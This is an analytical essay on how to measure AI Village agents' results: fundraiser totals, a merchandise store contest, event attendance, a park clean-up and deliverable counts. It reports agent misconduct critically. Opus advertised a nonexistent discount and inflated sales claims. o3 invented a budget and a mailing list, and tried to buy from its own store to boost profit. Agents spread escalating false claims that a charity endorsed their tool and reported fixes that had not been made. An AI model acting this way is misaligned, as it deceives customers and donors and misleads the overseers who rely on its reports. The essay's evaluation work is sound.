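The 2026 agents raised more than twice the uncorrected 2025 total of $232, but only 26% of the corrected total, $1,984.

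It is less clear that the mistake cost MSF any money. The agents raised about $300 in the eight weekdays before the organiser corrected them and about $210 in the next nine, so they were slower after they learned the real record. This is weak evidence, because the anniversary and the first deadline probably increased early donations, and many of the likely donors had already given by the second half. Still, there is no sign that a higher target would have brought in much more.

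The mistake was easy to prevent. The 2025 total was on AI Digest's timeline and, in rounded form, in the title of Tekofsky's recap. The larger of the two JustGiving pages alone showed more than six times the agents' figure. When a goal invites comparison with an earlier one, the organisers should look up the earlier result and put it in the opening message, with its source pages and the date they counted it. For this campaign, "$1,984 from two JustGiving pages on 9 May 2025" would have been enough, and the agents would also have known what to count in 2026.

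### Why the total fell

Tekofsky's explanation for the fall includes the smaller audience, the faded novelty, the closed chat and the promotion aimed at other AIs. All four are plausible, but some have much better support than others.

There is some evidence that the audience was smaller in 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 struggled to reach ten in 2026. The first campaign also took place while interest in the project was growing quickly. AI Digest's Twitter account grew from about 800 to 3,800 followers in the two and a half months before 5 June 2025, according to its funding appeal, and the news site TechCrunch covered the Village. But follower counts are only a rough guide to how many people were watching the agents, and an even rougher guide to how many were willing to give.

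The donor numbers fit this explanation less well. A smaller audience should mainly reduce the number of donors, but that number fell by about a third while the average gift fell by three-fifths. If the 17 donors of 2026 had given $76 each, as in 2025, the campaign would have raised about $1,300. If it had drawn 26 donors, as in 2025, and they had given the 2026 average of $30, it would have raised $780. So most of the fall comes from smaller gifts. A smaller audience could still be the main cause if the viewers who left were the most generous, or if a few large gifts inflated the 2025 average.

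The closed chat might help explain the smaller gifts. People who have spent an hour helping an agent with its email may well give more than people who come across a blog post. But viewers also took up a lot of the 2025 agents' time by getting them to play Wordle, watch cat videos and write maths exercises in Spanish. Nobody has compared what viewers who chatted gave with what those who didn't gave, so the size and even the direction of the effect are guesses.

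The novelty explanation has the least evidence. Tekofsky correctly points out that people were using agents at work by 2026, but this doesn't show that they had lost interest in a charity drive run by agents. The messages donors left on Every.org are enthusiastic about the experiment, and one calls the agents "trailblazers", but people who were bored by the idea would not have donated and left a message.

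The promotion aimed at other AIs is the best documented part, because the posts are public. On ClawPrint, Claude Opus wrote all but 190 of more than 187,000 comments, so it was mostly talking to itself. Gemini noticed the same problem on these sites and made a list of threads to avoid. The agents also asked other AIs to tell their humans to donate, and the joint gift from a person and a Claude agent suggests that this can work. But promotion to AIs seems unlikely to have worked as well as an appeal to people.

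The approval rule was also one of the causes. Binksmith explains that the organisers approve a message to a stranger only if it would provide substantial value to the recipient. This is a sensible defence against spam, but a request for money will usually fail the test. The agents needed no approval to contact AIs outside the Village, so the rule left them with an audience that mostly couldn't donate. The rule only partly explains why they chose that audience, because they had spent the week before the fundraiser talking to outside agents, and Tekofsky thinks they simply carried on.

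The choice of charity may have mattered too. In 2025 the agents picked two charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, and this suited readers of the EA Forum. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) posted an appeal for MSF there, someone replied to warn the agents about spam and complain that they hadn't made clear what MSF had to do with effective altruism. However, the forum may not have raised much for either campaign. The 2025 agents' last-day appeal there seems to have raised nothing, as the total was $1,984 both before and after it.

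## Profit in the merchandise store contest

Every sale in the store contest went through one company, Printful, where each agent had its own account, whereas the fundraiser's money came in through several platforms. The contest ended on 15 July 2025, and the organiser's closing message the next day listed each store's profit, revenue and number of orders. AI Digest reproduces the message in full, and the last two columns of the table are calculated from its figures.

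| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Profit margin | Profit per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | 22.3% | $5.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | 34.3% | $8.50 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | 35.1% | $4.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | 20.8% | $5.50 |
| All four | 44 | $979 | $255 | 26.0% | $5.80 |

Opus won clearly, with almost twice Sonnet's profit, although the other three stores together made $3 more than Opus did.

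### Where the profit comes from

Printful prints goods on demand. An agent uploads a design, picks a product such as a T-shirt and sets a price. When somebody orders the product, Printful prints and ships it and charges the store a base cost. The store keeps the rest of the price, so a shirt with a base cost of $12 and a price of $20 would earn it $8. The agents didn't have to buy stock in advance, which suited them because they had no money.

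It is hard to lose money this way. According to AI Digest's machine-written account of the days after the contest, Gemini tried to price its shirts below the base cost and couldn't get past Printful's "Continue" button. It thought this was a bug until a viewer explained the problem. The worst possible score was therefore zero, and an agent that opened a shop and sold nothing would have tied with one that never opened a shop. The contest didn't test whether agents can avoid buying stock they can't sell, which is a risk for ordinary shopkeepers.

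The profit also leaves out the cost of running the agents. Binksmith's figure of about $10,000 a month for June 2026 allows a rough estimate. With 15 agents running four hours on each of that month's 22 weekdays, the cost was about $7.60 per agent-hour. At that rate, the contest's 31 runtime hours, or 124 agent-hours, would cost about $940. Prices for the 2025 models were different, so the real cost could easily have been half or double this. Even half would be well above the $255 the four stores earned together.

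### A different winner for each metric

Opus ranks first by profit, revenue and number of orders, but third by profit margin (the share of revenue that a store keeps) and profit per order.

| Metric | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Opus | Sonnet | o3 | Gemini |
| Profit margin | o3 | Sonnet | Opus | Gemini |
| Profit per order | Sonnet | Gemini | Opus | o3 |

o3 is first by one metric and last by another because its orders were small. They averaged about $14, while those at the other stores averaged between $23 and $27. o3 kept a large share of each sale, but there wasn't much to share.

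Some of these rankings depend on very little money. Gemini beats Opus on profit per order by 25 cents. Gemini had only four orders, so it would have lost that lead if one customer had paid just over a dollar less. The margins of o3 and Sonnet are within one percentage point of each other. The organiser probably rounded the amounts to whole dollars, so the exact figures might put Sonnet first.

Some of the prices during the contest may also have been defaults that the agents never noticed, so a margin does not necessarily reflect a pricing decision. After the contest, according to the same machine-written account, Opus discovered that Printful had automatically priced one of its shirts at $32 in small and $36 in the largest size. A viewer had to talk it through changing the price to $20.

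Profit is still the right primary metric, because the organisers told the agents that it would decide the contest. The other metrics help explain how Opus won. Opus had three times as many orders as Sonnet but made less profit on each. With seven more orders at its usual profit per order, Sonnet would have overtaken Opus while still having far fewer orders.

### What 44 orders can show

The sales are good evidence that agents in mid-2025 could open online shops and get people to buy from them, but much weaker evidence about which model was better at it.

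If two equally good stores shared 32 orders and a coin toss decided where each order went, one of them would get 24 or more, as Opus did against Sonnet, less than 1% of the time. This kind of luck is therefore a poor explanation for Opus's lead. But o3 and Gemini had only 12 orders between them. With 12 coin tosses, one of two equal stores would get eight or more about 39% of the time, so o3 and Gemini could easily have swapped places.

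Orders are also less independent than coin tosses. AI Digest's machine-written summary of the contest attributes Opus's win partly to a surge of early customers. If a few fans placed several orders each, Opus's lead would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. The organiser's message gives the number of orders but not the number of customers, which would be a useful secondary metric.

The stores were also open for different lengths of time. According to the machine-written summary, Opus opened its store and made its first sale on 30 June, while o3's store went live around 8 July. Gemini's store opened 13 days before the end, according to the organisers' notes on Gemini 2.5 Pro's essay, and Sonnet's opened before that. Sonnet therefore took at least 13 days to get eight orders, while o3 got the same number in about a week. o3 might have finished second if it had opened earlier,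 but opening a store quickly is part of the job, and the contest was right to reward it.

A repeat with fresh copies of the same models might also have gone differently. Much of Opus's advertising consisted of articles on Telegraph, a website (not the newspaper) where it could publish without verifying an email address. According to the summary, it wrote more than 25. Another copy of Opus might never have found the site. Opus's store did best in this contest, which makes it somewhat more likely that Opus 4 was the best of the four models at selling. We can infer almost nothing about the models from the order of the other three.

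### What the agents believed

Only one of the four agents knew how many orders it had.

| Agent | Orders in the Printful account | Orders the agent believed it had | AI-written summary of the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | About 40 | 40 orders |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 8 | 8 orders |
| o3 | 8 | 0 | No sales |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0 | Never listed a product |

The order counts the agents believed add up to 48, close to the true total of 44, but only because Opus's error happened to roughly cancel out the other two agents' errors.

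The organiser thought that Opus had been misreading Printful's interface. According to AI Digest's machine-written account, Opus saw "(4) Orders" in its browser window's title and took this for the total, although it covered only active orders. This can't be the whole explanation, because it would have led Opus to think there were four orders, not 40. Opus may have added the number to its tally each time it saw it, counting the same orders repeatedly, but this is a guess.

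The organiser had a simpler explanation for o3 and Gemini: they probably hadn't checked their orders pages lately. o3's mistake nearly affected the result. According to the machine-written summary, o3 tried to order something from its own store shortly before the deadline but couldn't load its payment details in time. The order would have raised the profit in o3's account, even though whoever paid for it would have lost money overall. The organisers' one-sentence rule did not forbid this. A future contest should exclude purchases by the agents and staff.

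Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary is wrong about the same three agents in much the same way, probably because the model relied on what those agents wrote during the contest. Its summary of the next two days gives the correct order counts, because by then the organiser had posted them in the chat. A scorer can expect machine-written summaries to repeat the agents' errors unless somebody corrected them within the period the summary covers.

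In its essay, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had only a day left to list its bear T-shirt and finally settled on Redbubble, another print-on-demand site. The organisers added a note saying that Gemini had actually uploaded the shirt to Printful with five days to spare and that, as far as they know, its attempt to open a second store on Redbubble failed. By the end, Gemini was describing its store as a "ghost town", and it expressed shock on learning that it had made four sales.

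The summary also overstates how much Sonnet relied on low prices. Sonnet made more profit per order than any other agent, so it wasn't giving up its profit to win customers. The summary describes "discount warfare" and T-shirts at $14.99, but eight T-shirts at that price would have brought in about $120, and Sonnet's revenue was $198. Unless the revenue includes postage, some customers must have bought several things or something more expensive.

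The organisers' later figures don't match the accounts either. In the review of 2025, Tekofsky writes that the agents made $200 selling merchandise, and in another passage calls this "$200 in sales". The four stores had $979 in sales and $255 in profit, so the figure is somewhat too low for profit and far too low for sales. It might be Sonnet's revenue ($198) or the combined profit of Opus and Sonnet ($194), but the review doesn't explain it. Tekofsky also gives the profit of Opus's competitors as about $40. That is roughly their average, but Sonnet made three times as much as Gemini. The closing message is the better source for these numbers, because its author had just looked at the accounts.

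### What distorted the contest

Tekofsky mentions that the Village's viewers were often its customers. Nobody has published how many of the 44 orders came from them, but some of the products would have interested few other people, such as the AI Village stickers that Opus sold first. AI Digest's machine-written account mentions a viewer who bought a shirt in extra small, the only size on offer, and couldn't wear it. That viewer presumably wanted to support the agents or own a souvenir. The sale counts towards profit, but it isn't evidence that an agent can design a shirt people want to wear.

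Most of the agents' T-shirts came in a single size, because the agents hadn't realised that Printful requires the seller to click on every size. They must have lost some sales as a result. A shop that depended on strangers would probably have lost more, since strangers have less reason to buy a shirt that doesn't fit.

Viewers also interfered with what the agents sold. On the second day, several flooded the chat with invented market news: squirrel merchandise was up 225%, a presidential decree was subsidising Japanese bears, and goldfish were up 9,872%. Gemini immediately dropped its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower, and drew a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. The organisers say Gemini was the only agent to sell merchandise inspired by the hoax, although the AI-written summary credits Sonnet with a squirrel shirt.

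The hoax shows that Gemini was gullible, but it may not have hurt Gemini's sales. Viewers who had watched the joke unfold were the people most likely to buy a bear shirt from an AI agent, so a design showing a flower made of neurons might have sold worse.

Opus misled its customers. In its Telegraph articles, it advertised a 38.5% "mystery discount" and claimed in one headline to have had nine orders in an hour, which would have been more than a third of all the orders it ever received. o3 went through the checkout in Opus's store, found no discount and published an article called "No, Opus Doesn't Have a 38.5% Discount". Opus replied that this only added to the mystery.

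The accounts also make the discount implausible. Opus's average order brought in $23.50 and had $18.25 in costs. With 38.5% off, the customer would have paid about $14.45, and Opus would have lost almost $4 per order.

It is unclear whether Opus believed in the discount, and Tekofsky later examined the wider problem of agents making false claims across the Village's goals. For the contest, the number of sales the claim produced matters more. o3's article came late, since the essay by Gemini 2.5 Pro links to it on 14 July, the day before the contest ended. The AI-written summary dates the article to Day 109, but that must be wrong because Day 109 was a Saturday after the contest. Opus therefore had most of the contest to benefit from any false advertising. A scorer could compare the articles' dates with the order dates in Opus's Printful account. If many orders followed the discount articles,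 the organisers should report that next to the profit, or decide before the next contest that sales made through false claims don't count.

The contest had different rules before and after the organisers closed the chat. According to their notes, they wanted to see which strategies the agents would choose without human advice. The notes don't give a date for the closure. However, a viewer suggested that Opus adopt the persona of a "dark overlord", and the notes place that persona after Gemini's store opened around 2 July. The chat was therefore probably open for at least the first five of the contest's 14 weekdays.

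Those days mattered a great deal for the result. According to the machine-written summary, viewers solved CAPTCHAs for both Claude agents. Opus then spent more than 75 minutes trying to create its store before a viewer pointed out that its chosen name was too long. It made its first sale later the same day. Tekofsky's review lists the merchandise money among the results achieved "with chat closed to humans", and describes those results as almost fully autonomous. This is too generous to Opus, the winner, which might have lost several more days without the viewer's hint. Staff also helped Gemini by restarting its computer and showing it that it had been misclicking.

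The organisers reopened the chat on 16 July for the holiday after the contest, which may be why Binksmith's FAQ dates the chat's closing as late as August.

### No second contest in 2026

The organisers repeated the fundraiser and the event in 2026, but apparently not the store contest. No post about a second one appears in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* as of late November 2026, or in the AI Village newsletter up to July. A year after the original contest, the #best room held a different one. According to AI Digest's machine-written summary, its agents took turns from 29 June to 3 July 2026 playing people who needed an assistant, such as a bookshop owner planning an anniversary, and then voted unanimously for Claude Opus 4.8 as the best assistant. This contest had no customers or sales, so its result can't be compared with the 2025 profits.

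It is therefore unknown whether newer agents would sell more in the Village, although Anthropic reports that its own AI-run shop did better with newer models, new instructions and more tools. A second Village contest would need different advertising, because the organisers now have to approve advertising posts and would probably not allow 25 articles about a mystery discount.

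## Attendance at the events the agents organised

The organisers repeated the event goal, so there is a headcount for each year. The first event, on 18 June 2025, drew 23 people to Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear a story the agents had written. The target was 100. The second, on 13 June 2026, drew 15 people to a hired venue in the same city for an evening of demonstrations and games. It had no target, but more than 70 people had said they would come.

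The 2025 count has better support than the 2026 count. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* gives it as 23, and Schiavo, in *PRIMARY HOPE*, her account of facilitating the event, mentions both "20-odd" people and "25 or so". These figures may differ only in whether they include the facilitator and the person running the livestream. The 2026 count comes from a machine-written summary by AI Digest. It is probably right, because agents in the other chat room made web pages about the number that same evening, including one with the file name "the-fifteen-bodies".

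### Preparation, budget and publicity

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Wednesday 18 June, from 7 p.m. | Saturday 13 June, 7 to 10 p.m. |
| Place | Dolores Park | The Fold, with room for about 150 people |
| Lineup | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout; GPT-4.1, then o4-mini, then Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6; Claude Fable 5 during preparation only |
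| Days from goal to event | 33 | 5 |
| Days from choosing the place to the event | About 8 | 5 |
| Budget | None | Venue, printing, food and a cake; total unknown |
| Main publicity | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter account | AI Digest's newsletter and an invitation page |
| Programme | An interactive story, read aloud | Live demonstrations, questions and writing games |

The 2025 agents had much more time, but they spent most of it looking for somewhere to hold the event. In 26 days they sent eight emails to venues: four from Claude Opus 4, three from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from o3, whose main job was finding a venue. They had no money, but o3 had invented a budget in the first hours of the goal and the others believed it was real. Sonnet was already negotiating with one venue when it learned that the price was $7,500.

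Free venues had other drawbacks. According to the machine-written summary on AI Digest's page for the goal, one city building required an application 30 days ahead, and the Oakland library's room closed at 5:30 p.m. on Saturdays, while the agents wanted to start at 7. Probably on 10 June, the organisers told the agents to stop looking and pick a park, which left them eight days to invite people to a specific place.

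The 2026 agents had a venue, a date and an invitation page by the middle of their first afternoon. That left them five days to invite people, so the 2025 and 2026 agents differed much less in the time they had for invitations than in total preparation time. The 2025 agents had 48 runtime hours for the whole goal. The 2026 agents had between 20 and 40 before the day of the event, depending on whether the Village was already running eight hours a day that week.

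The 2026 lineup also changed before the event, and agents outside it helped. Claude Fable 5 joined on the second day and did much of the testing, but Anthropic suspended access to the model just before the event because of a US export control directive. Agents from the #rest room, which had a different goal that week, built a guestbook for the event. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also removed spam from a page that the hosts were about to project on the wall.

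The biggest gap in the records is the event's cost. AI Digest's summary mentions the rental agreement, a trip to Costco, printing at FedEx and a cake from a bakery, but no amounts. One of the agents' code repositories contains the budget, according to its description, so someone could look up the cost there. Knowing it would help a scorer interpret the headcount, since the 2025 agents drew 23 people to a park without spending anything.

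The two years also differed in who reached the guests. In 2025 Sonnet promoted the event on its own Twitter account, which had more than 400 followers by the end of the goal. The agents made several sign-up forms that the public couldn't open, and o3 kept typing links from memory and getting them wrong until viewers taught the agents to paste them.

In 2026, AI Digest's newsletter went out on the first night, and 37 people had signed up by the next morning. Sign-ups passed 50 later that day and 70 by the day of the event. GPT-5.5 had written a paragraph for the newsletter, but AI Digest had built up its subscribers over several years, so the sign-ups are weak evidence that the agents can find an audience themselves.

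### Five possible scores

A scorer could judge an event in at least five ways, and the two events have different blanks.

| Score | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Yes | Yes |
| Attendance | 23 | 15 |
| Attendance as a share of the target | 23% | No target |
| Attendance as a share of sign-ups | Unknown; 8 people had signed up two days before | At most 21% |
| Quality as judged by guests | Survey sent, no published results | No known survey |

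The 2025 agents could have failed even the simple test of whether their event happened. Two days before it, they had nobody to run it in person and thought nobody had signed up. Then Claude Opus 4 opened the sign-up form and found eight real responses. It emailed two of the respondents to ask for help, and both agreed, but by then Schiavo had answered a tweet from Sonnet. Since three people were willing to help, the event probably didn't depend on any one of them.

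The headcount doesn't measure how long people stayed. The 2025 agents had planned an hour, while the 2026 event lasted three. If everybody had stayed to the planned end, the 2025 event would have had 23 person-hours and the 2026 event 45 (a person-hour is one person present for one hour), so the ranking would reverse. Nobody seems to have recorded when guests arrived or left. A second headcount halfway through would remove most of this uncertainty with almost no effort.

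The share of the target reached is weak evidence of how well the agents did, because a stranger suggested the target of 100. By the day before the event, the agents had a much more realistic estimate, and Sonnet told Schiavo by email to expect 20 to 25 people. This excellent forecast deserves some separate credit. But forecast accuracy would be a bad replacement for the target, since agents could score well by always predicting a small crowd.

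Of the five figures, the ratio of guests to sign-ups is the least useful for judging the agents. In 2025, 23 people came and only eight had signed up two days earlier, so the ratio may have been close to three guests per sign-up, compared with one guest for every five sign-ups in 2026. But sign-ups in 2025 were low partly because the form often didn't work. Fixing the form would have lowered the ratio, and so would any publicity that attracted people who were only mildly interested. The ratio is more useful for planning, since it suggests that agents with 70 sign-ups should probably buy food for fewer than 70 people.

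### Who the guests were

Schiavo writes that she knew most of the people in the park. They included her fiancé and one of her bosses at Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Others were interested in AI safety. One guest said they had flown in from Austin, Texas.

This makes the attendance of 23 harder to interpret. Schiavo had offered to help only the day before. If her friends came because of her, then the agents recruited one well-connected volunteer and she recruited much of the audience. Finding such a volunteer is an achievement for an event organiser, but it's different from persuading 23 people to come. Her acquaintances may instead have heard about the event from the agents' tweets, or already followed the Village. Schiavo doesn't say in her account who invited whom.

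In 2026, two of Schiavo's friends helped with the demonstrations and games. If the 15 attendees include Schiavo and these two friends, there were only 12 guests. Leaving the three out would lower the attendance figure by a fifth, so the scorer should count hosts and helpers separately. Somebody at the door could also ask each guest how they heard about the event. With 23 people, this would take a few minutes, and the answers would show how many came because of something an agent did.

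### What the guests thought

After the 2025 event, the agents sent out a survey. According to Schiavo, it asked how satisfied people were with the story and which flavours of cake they preferred. The agents had decided on a second gathering with cake, and they planned it for 29 June. The organisers' recap mentions the survey and the second gathering, but it gives no survey results and no headcount for the gathering.

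The remaining evidence is a few first-hand remarks. Schiavo said of the story, *Resonance*, "It wasn't the best story, but it was a story". She reports that the audience chuckled at certain points, and that another guest thought the plot would have had fewer holes if the agents had written it as plain text instead of slides. The guests voted at three points on what the hero should do. After the first vote, the next slide made no sense, and everybody had to wait while the agents fixed it.

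The agents had been trying to order pizza for Schiavo, without a credit card, when a stranger from a nearby running group walked over and offered the audience several leftover cheese pizzas. A guest confirmed in the Village's chat that evening that nobody present had arranged it and added, "We were all pretty spooked". The agents had nothing to do with the pizza, but it probably made the evening better, so it would have raised the scores on a satisfaction survey.

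There is even less evidence for 2026. The organisers asked the agents afterwards for one thing that went well and one to improve, but there is no mention in the summary of them asking the guests. One guest, Toshi, told the agents during the event that it felt like a "generic AI creativity lab". The guests also submitted 13 pieces of writing to a projected page, including a haiku and a plan for a Dead Sea oceanographers' dinner. These show that people took part, but the number of pieces doesn't show how many, because somebody who signed as Nox contributed to at least two.

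A usable score would need only two or three questions, worded the same way each year. "Would you come to another one?" would work well for both a story in a park and an evening of demonstrations. A human helper should hand out the questions before people leave, because those who answer a survey sent later will mostly be people who enjoyed the event.

### The mailing list of 93 people

The 2025 agents' worst waste of time was the mailing list that o3 had made up. o3 told Sonnet to look up the 93 contacts, and Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file. The file, "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", was empty, but having a document with that name made the list seem more real. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the missing names.

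Several people in the chat told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. According to the machine-written summary, o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and got the addresses of the other agents and the Village's helpdesk. Sonnet's version also included three venues.

On 13 June an organiser told the agents that they had not lost any sign-ups, that one agent had probably hallucinated the responses, and that "you all recorded it to your memory". A single false statement could survive for so long because each agent starts afresh from its notes many times a day, and a line about 93 contacts looks the same whether the agent saw the contacts or only heard about them. When four agents compare notes, they seem to have separate sources, although the claim came from o3 in every case.

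Correction by humans doesn't always help either. Kozobarich describes how the agents spent a day searching for an imaginary document and took the humans' denials for gaslighting. One of the agents later wrote a history that presented the incident as the moment they chose to trust their shared experience over official statements. The document may well be the same list, although Kozobarich doesn't identify it.

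The lost time was about a sixth of the goal's runtime hours, and those four days may have mattered more than most. If the recap's order is correct, the search began after the agents had settled on the park, so it took up four of the last seven weekdays before the event. In the machine-written summary, the agents discuss the list a week earlier, on 3 June, so the timing is uncertain. It is also impossible to tell how many more guests would have come without the search, given how the agents spent the rest of their time. Gemini, for example, was still trying to get a phone account after the agents had stopped looking for venues.

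The hours agents spend acting on invented facts would be a good secondary metric for any goal that lasts several weeks. Every message in the organisers' logs has a timestamp, so a reader can find when a false claim first appeared and when the last agent stopped acting on it. This metric would explain more about the 2025 event than the gap between 23 and 100 attendees does.

### Better preparation and missed cues in 2026

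The account of the 2026 event mentions no such hallucination. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the venue's address was wrong (29th Street instead of 26th) before it went on the flyers. Claude Fable 5 reviewed all the materials as "Sam", a shy guest with no technical background who won't ask for help. It found a game station where Sam would have got stuck and a sign with outdated times, and the agents fixed both the same day. When Schiavo asked the agents to cut the duplicated planning documents, they reduced them to one.

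Nearly everything within the agents' control before the event went better in 2026 than in 2025, but a scorer who looked only at attendance would conclude that the 2026 agents did worse. The live event went less well than the preparation. The agents were supposed to take turns welcoming the guests through text-to-speech software. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to Schiavo's cue because it was condensing its memory. The agents then had to repeat their lines because they had left out the text-to-speech command. Kimi K2.6 spoke only after Schiavo had called its name twice. In the next demonstration, Kimi missed its turn and Opus covered for it.

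Two days earlier, the same four agents had rehearsed that demonstration in under two and a half minutes without a mistake. But Opus 4.8 had started the rehearsal when all the agents were ready. At the venue, a human gave the cues whenever the room was ready, when an agent might be busy with something else. In a more realistic rehearsal, a person would have given the cues at unannounced times.

The scaffolding is partly responsible, since it makes agents stop regularly to rewrite their notes, and a different model in the same position might have missed the same cue. Kimi suggested never rewriting notes during a live slot. A scorer could use the logs to count how many cues the agents received and how many they answered within, say, 30 seconds. This would directly measure how well they ran the event while guests were watching.

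In the best-known failure of the evening, Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked the agents what it was. Gemini 3.5 Flash called it a utility knife, GPT-5.5 a piece of cloth or a strap, and Opus 4.8 a blank white rectangle. All three sounded confident. The agents could see very little of the room, so their mistakes may be due to a poor picture as well as poor image recognition. That doesn't excuse their confidence, since any of them could have said it couldn't tell.

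The guests may have enjoyed this more than the planned programme. When Toshi pressed the agents about how generic the event felt, Opus 4.8 replied that they had been "over-optimizing to not embarrass ourselves". AI Digest's summary, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, treats the coat hanger as the best demonstration of the night. The guests might disagree, but the summary's view is a good reason to ask them, because an event could easily score badly on a count of errors and well with its guests, or the reverse.

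### The park clean-up

In February 2026, between the two events, the organisers gave the agents the goal "Adopt a park and get it cleaned!", which has a physical result. A scorer can count the volunteers at a clean-up and the bags of litter they fill, and can compare photographs of the same spot before and after. The amount of litter removed matters more here than the number of volunteers, because three people who fill 20 bags have done more for a park than ten who fill five.

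According to the machine-written account in AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, the agents chose two parks based on complaints made to city authorities: Devoe Park in the Bronx and the San Francisco park where the 2025 event was held. By 12 February, six people had signed up for Devoe Park and three for the San Francisco park. The agents postponed the San Francisco clean-up because of the low sign-ups and because the city's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice. By the next day, 13 people had signed up in total, 10 of them for Devoe Park.

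Litter complaints may cover too large an area to measure the result of the clean-up. The account attributes 260 complaints to Devoe Park, but the message it quotes from Claude Haiku 4.5 attributes them to the park's whole zip code. If Haiku is right, one clean-up would hardly change the number, however well it went.

Two days before the clean-up, Gemini 3 Pro found that the agents' documents gave the wrong address for Devoe Park. Volunteers who followed it would have gone to another park three miles away. A scorer in Devoe Park might then have counted nobody, even if all ten people had kept their promise. The agents corrected the address in dozens of files.

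The only clean-up with a documented result took place somewhere else. A volunteer called Alice, who had been promoting the project on Tumblr, cleaned a park in Philadelphia by herself and sent the agents a report with before-and-after photographs. Because the agents hadn't adopted that park, the clean-up shouldn't count as a success under the wording of the goal. It is still good evidence that their work led to a cleaner park, and a scorer should report it on a separate line.

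The turnout and the amount of litter collected at Devoe Park are missing because the account stops on Friday 13 February, the day before the clean-up, although it already describes the coordination as successful. At the June event's turnout rate, two of the ten would have come. The actual number may well have been higher, since Alice planned to bring a group of four and two other volunteers had confirmed individually. The agents had prepared templates for recording evidence and documents for a review the following Monday, so their shared GitHub repository is the best place to look for the missing numbers.

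## Counting deliverables and checking what agents report

Donations, orders and guests come from people outside the Village, so the agents can't produce them alone. Many goals have no such result, at least not within a week, and the agents end with only what they made, such as web pages, documents and emails. A scorer can count these deliverables, and sometimes that count is the best score available.

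A count works well when the items are similar and take real effort to make. The museum goal at the end of 2025 came fairly close to meeting these conditions. The agents all made exhibits during the same five days, and Tekofsky counts 18 by Claude Opus 4.5 and eight by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This supports Tekofsky's claim that Opus worked at nearly twice Sonnet's pace, provided its exhibits were no worse, but the count doesn't measure quality.

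Counting deliverables is misleading when they take almost no effort to make. On ClawPrint, a site that had 37 writers and 3,366 posts according to Tekofsky, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 comments, or about 56 for every post. If it wrote them within the fundraiser's 68 or so runtime hours, it averaged 46 comments a minute, so a program must have been posting them. A scorer who added up deliverables would rank Opus far ahead of every other agent in that fundraiser, even though the comments probably raised almost no money.

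Kozobarich has a plausible explanation for this kind of excess. An agent with an open-ended goal often can't tell when it is done, so it picks its own signal, which may lead it to produce too much or stop too early. Counting documents would have rewarded one such case, in which agents were brainstorming tasks for human helpers. Within five minutes they had expanded a scavenger hunt to include time capsules buried around the world, a story chain across continents and an analytics dashboard, and o3 was already drawing the flowchart.

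### Four checks for each item

A scorer can avoid most of these problems by putting each deliverable through four checks.

1. It exists. The scorer finds the item itself, not just a message announcing it.
2. An outsider can open it. The scorer tries the link in a browser that isn't logged in to any of the agents' accounts, because a document that opens for its owner may be locked for everybody else.
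3. It does what it claims. For the benefits checker from the poverty goal, the scorer could enter the details of an invented family and see whether the answer is right.
4. Someone used it. This should be a person who is neither an agent nor one of the organisers.

Reporting how many items pass each check is better than combining the checks into one score. Checking all 187,270 comments is impractical, but a random sample of 100 usually estimates the pass rate to within ten percentage points.

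| Deliverable | Exists | An outsider can open it | Does what it claims | Someone used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum exhibits | 52 | 52 by direct link, 6 from the museum's main page | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outreach emails | About 300 | A few dozen reached a person | Most contained false claims | One charity replied, to decline |
| Survey for the experiment | Yes | Yes | No | 39 people, of 126 planned |
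| Claude Opus 4's benchmark tests | A fraction of the 50 claimed | Some were in locked documents | Some did nothing | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5's newsletter | Yes | Yes | Yes | 98 subscribers in a week |

### Exhibits and emails that didn't reach anyone

The museum's numbers come from AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025*, whose account of the week is machine-written. On the first day, 29 December 2025, the agents put their exhibits online through a service that asked visitors for an IP address as a password. None of these exhibits would have passed the second check. The agents moved them to Google Sites, but many later exhibits sent visitors to a login page. Agents would announce that they had fixed an exhibit, and the agents' own scans would show that it was still locked.

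At the end of the week, one agent's tally listed 52 exhibits as public and verified, enough for the agents to say they had exceeded their own target of 50. Forty-one of the exhibits were eligible for the hub, the museum's main page, but only six were on it and the other 35 were waiting.

Six is the better score here. The goal was to create a museum, and a visitor to the main page would have seen six exhibits. The other 46 were separate web pages that people could visit only if they had the links. But six understates the agents' work, since adding 35 links is a small job compared with making 35 exhibits. A scorer should therefore report both numbers.

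The summary also mentions 38 exhibits on "the hub" a day earlier, which doesn't match the figure of six. "The hub" may refer to a second hub that Claude Haiku 4.5 had put on GitHub.

The outreach emails did worse on every check. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in autumn 2025. They made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone, though the agents' sent-mail folders would still show all of them.

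Most of the emails also contained false claims. Heifer International, a charity, had turned down the benefits checker in two replies, one to Claude Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The others repeated this, and the claim became more exaggerated from email to email. Opus eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally", even though it had understood the refusal it received. Kozobarich quotes a version in which Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

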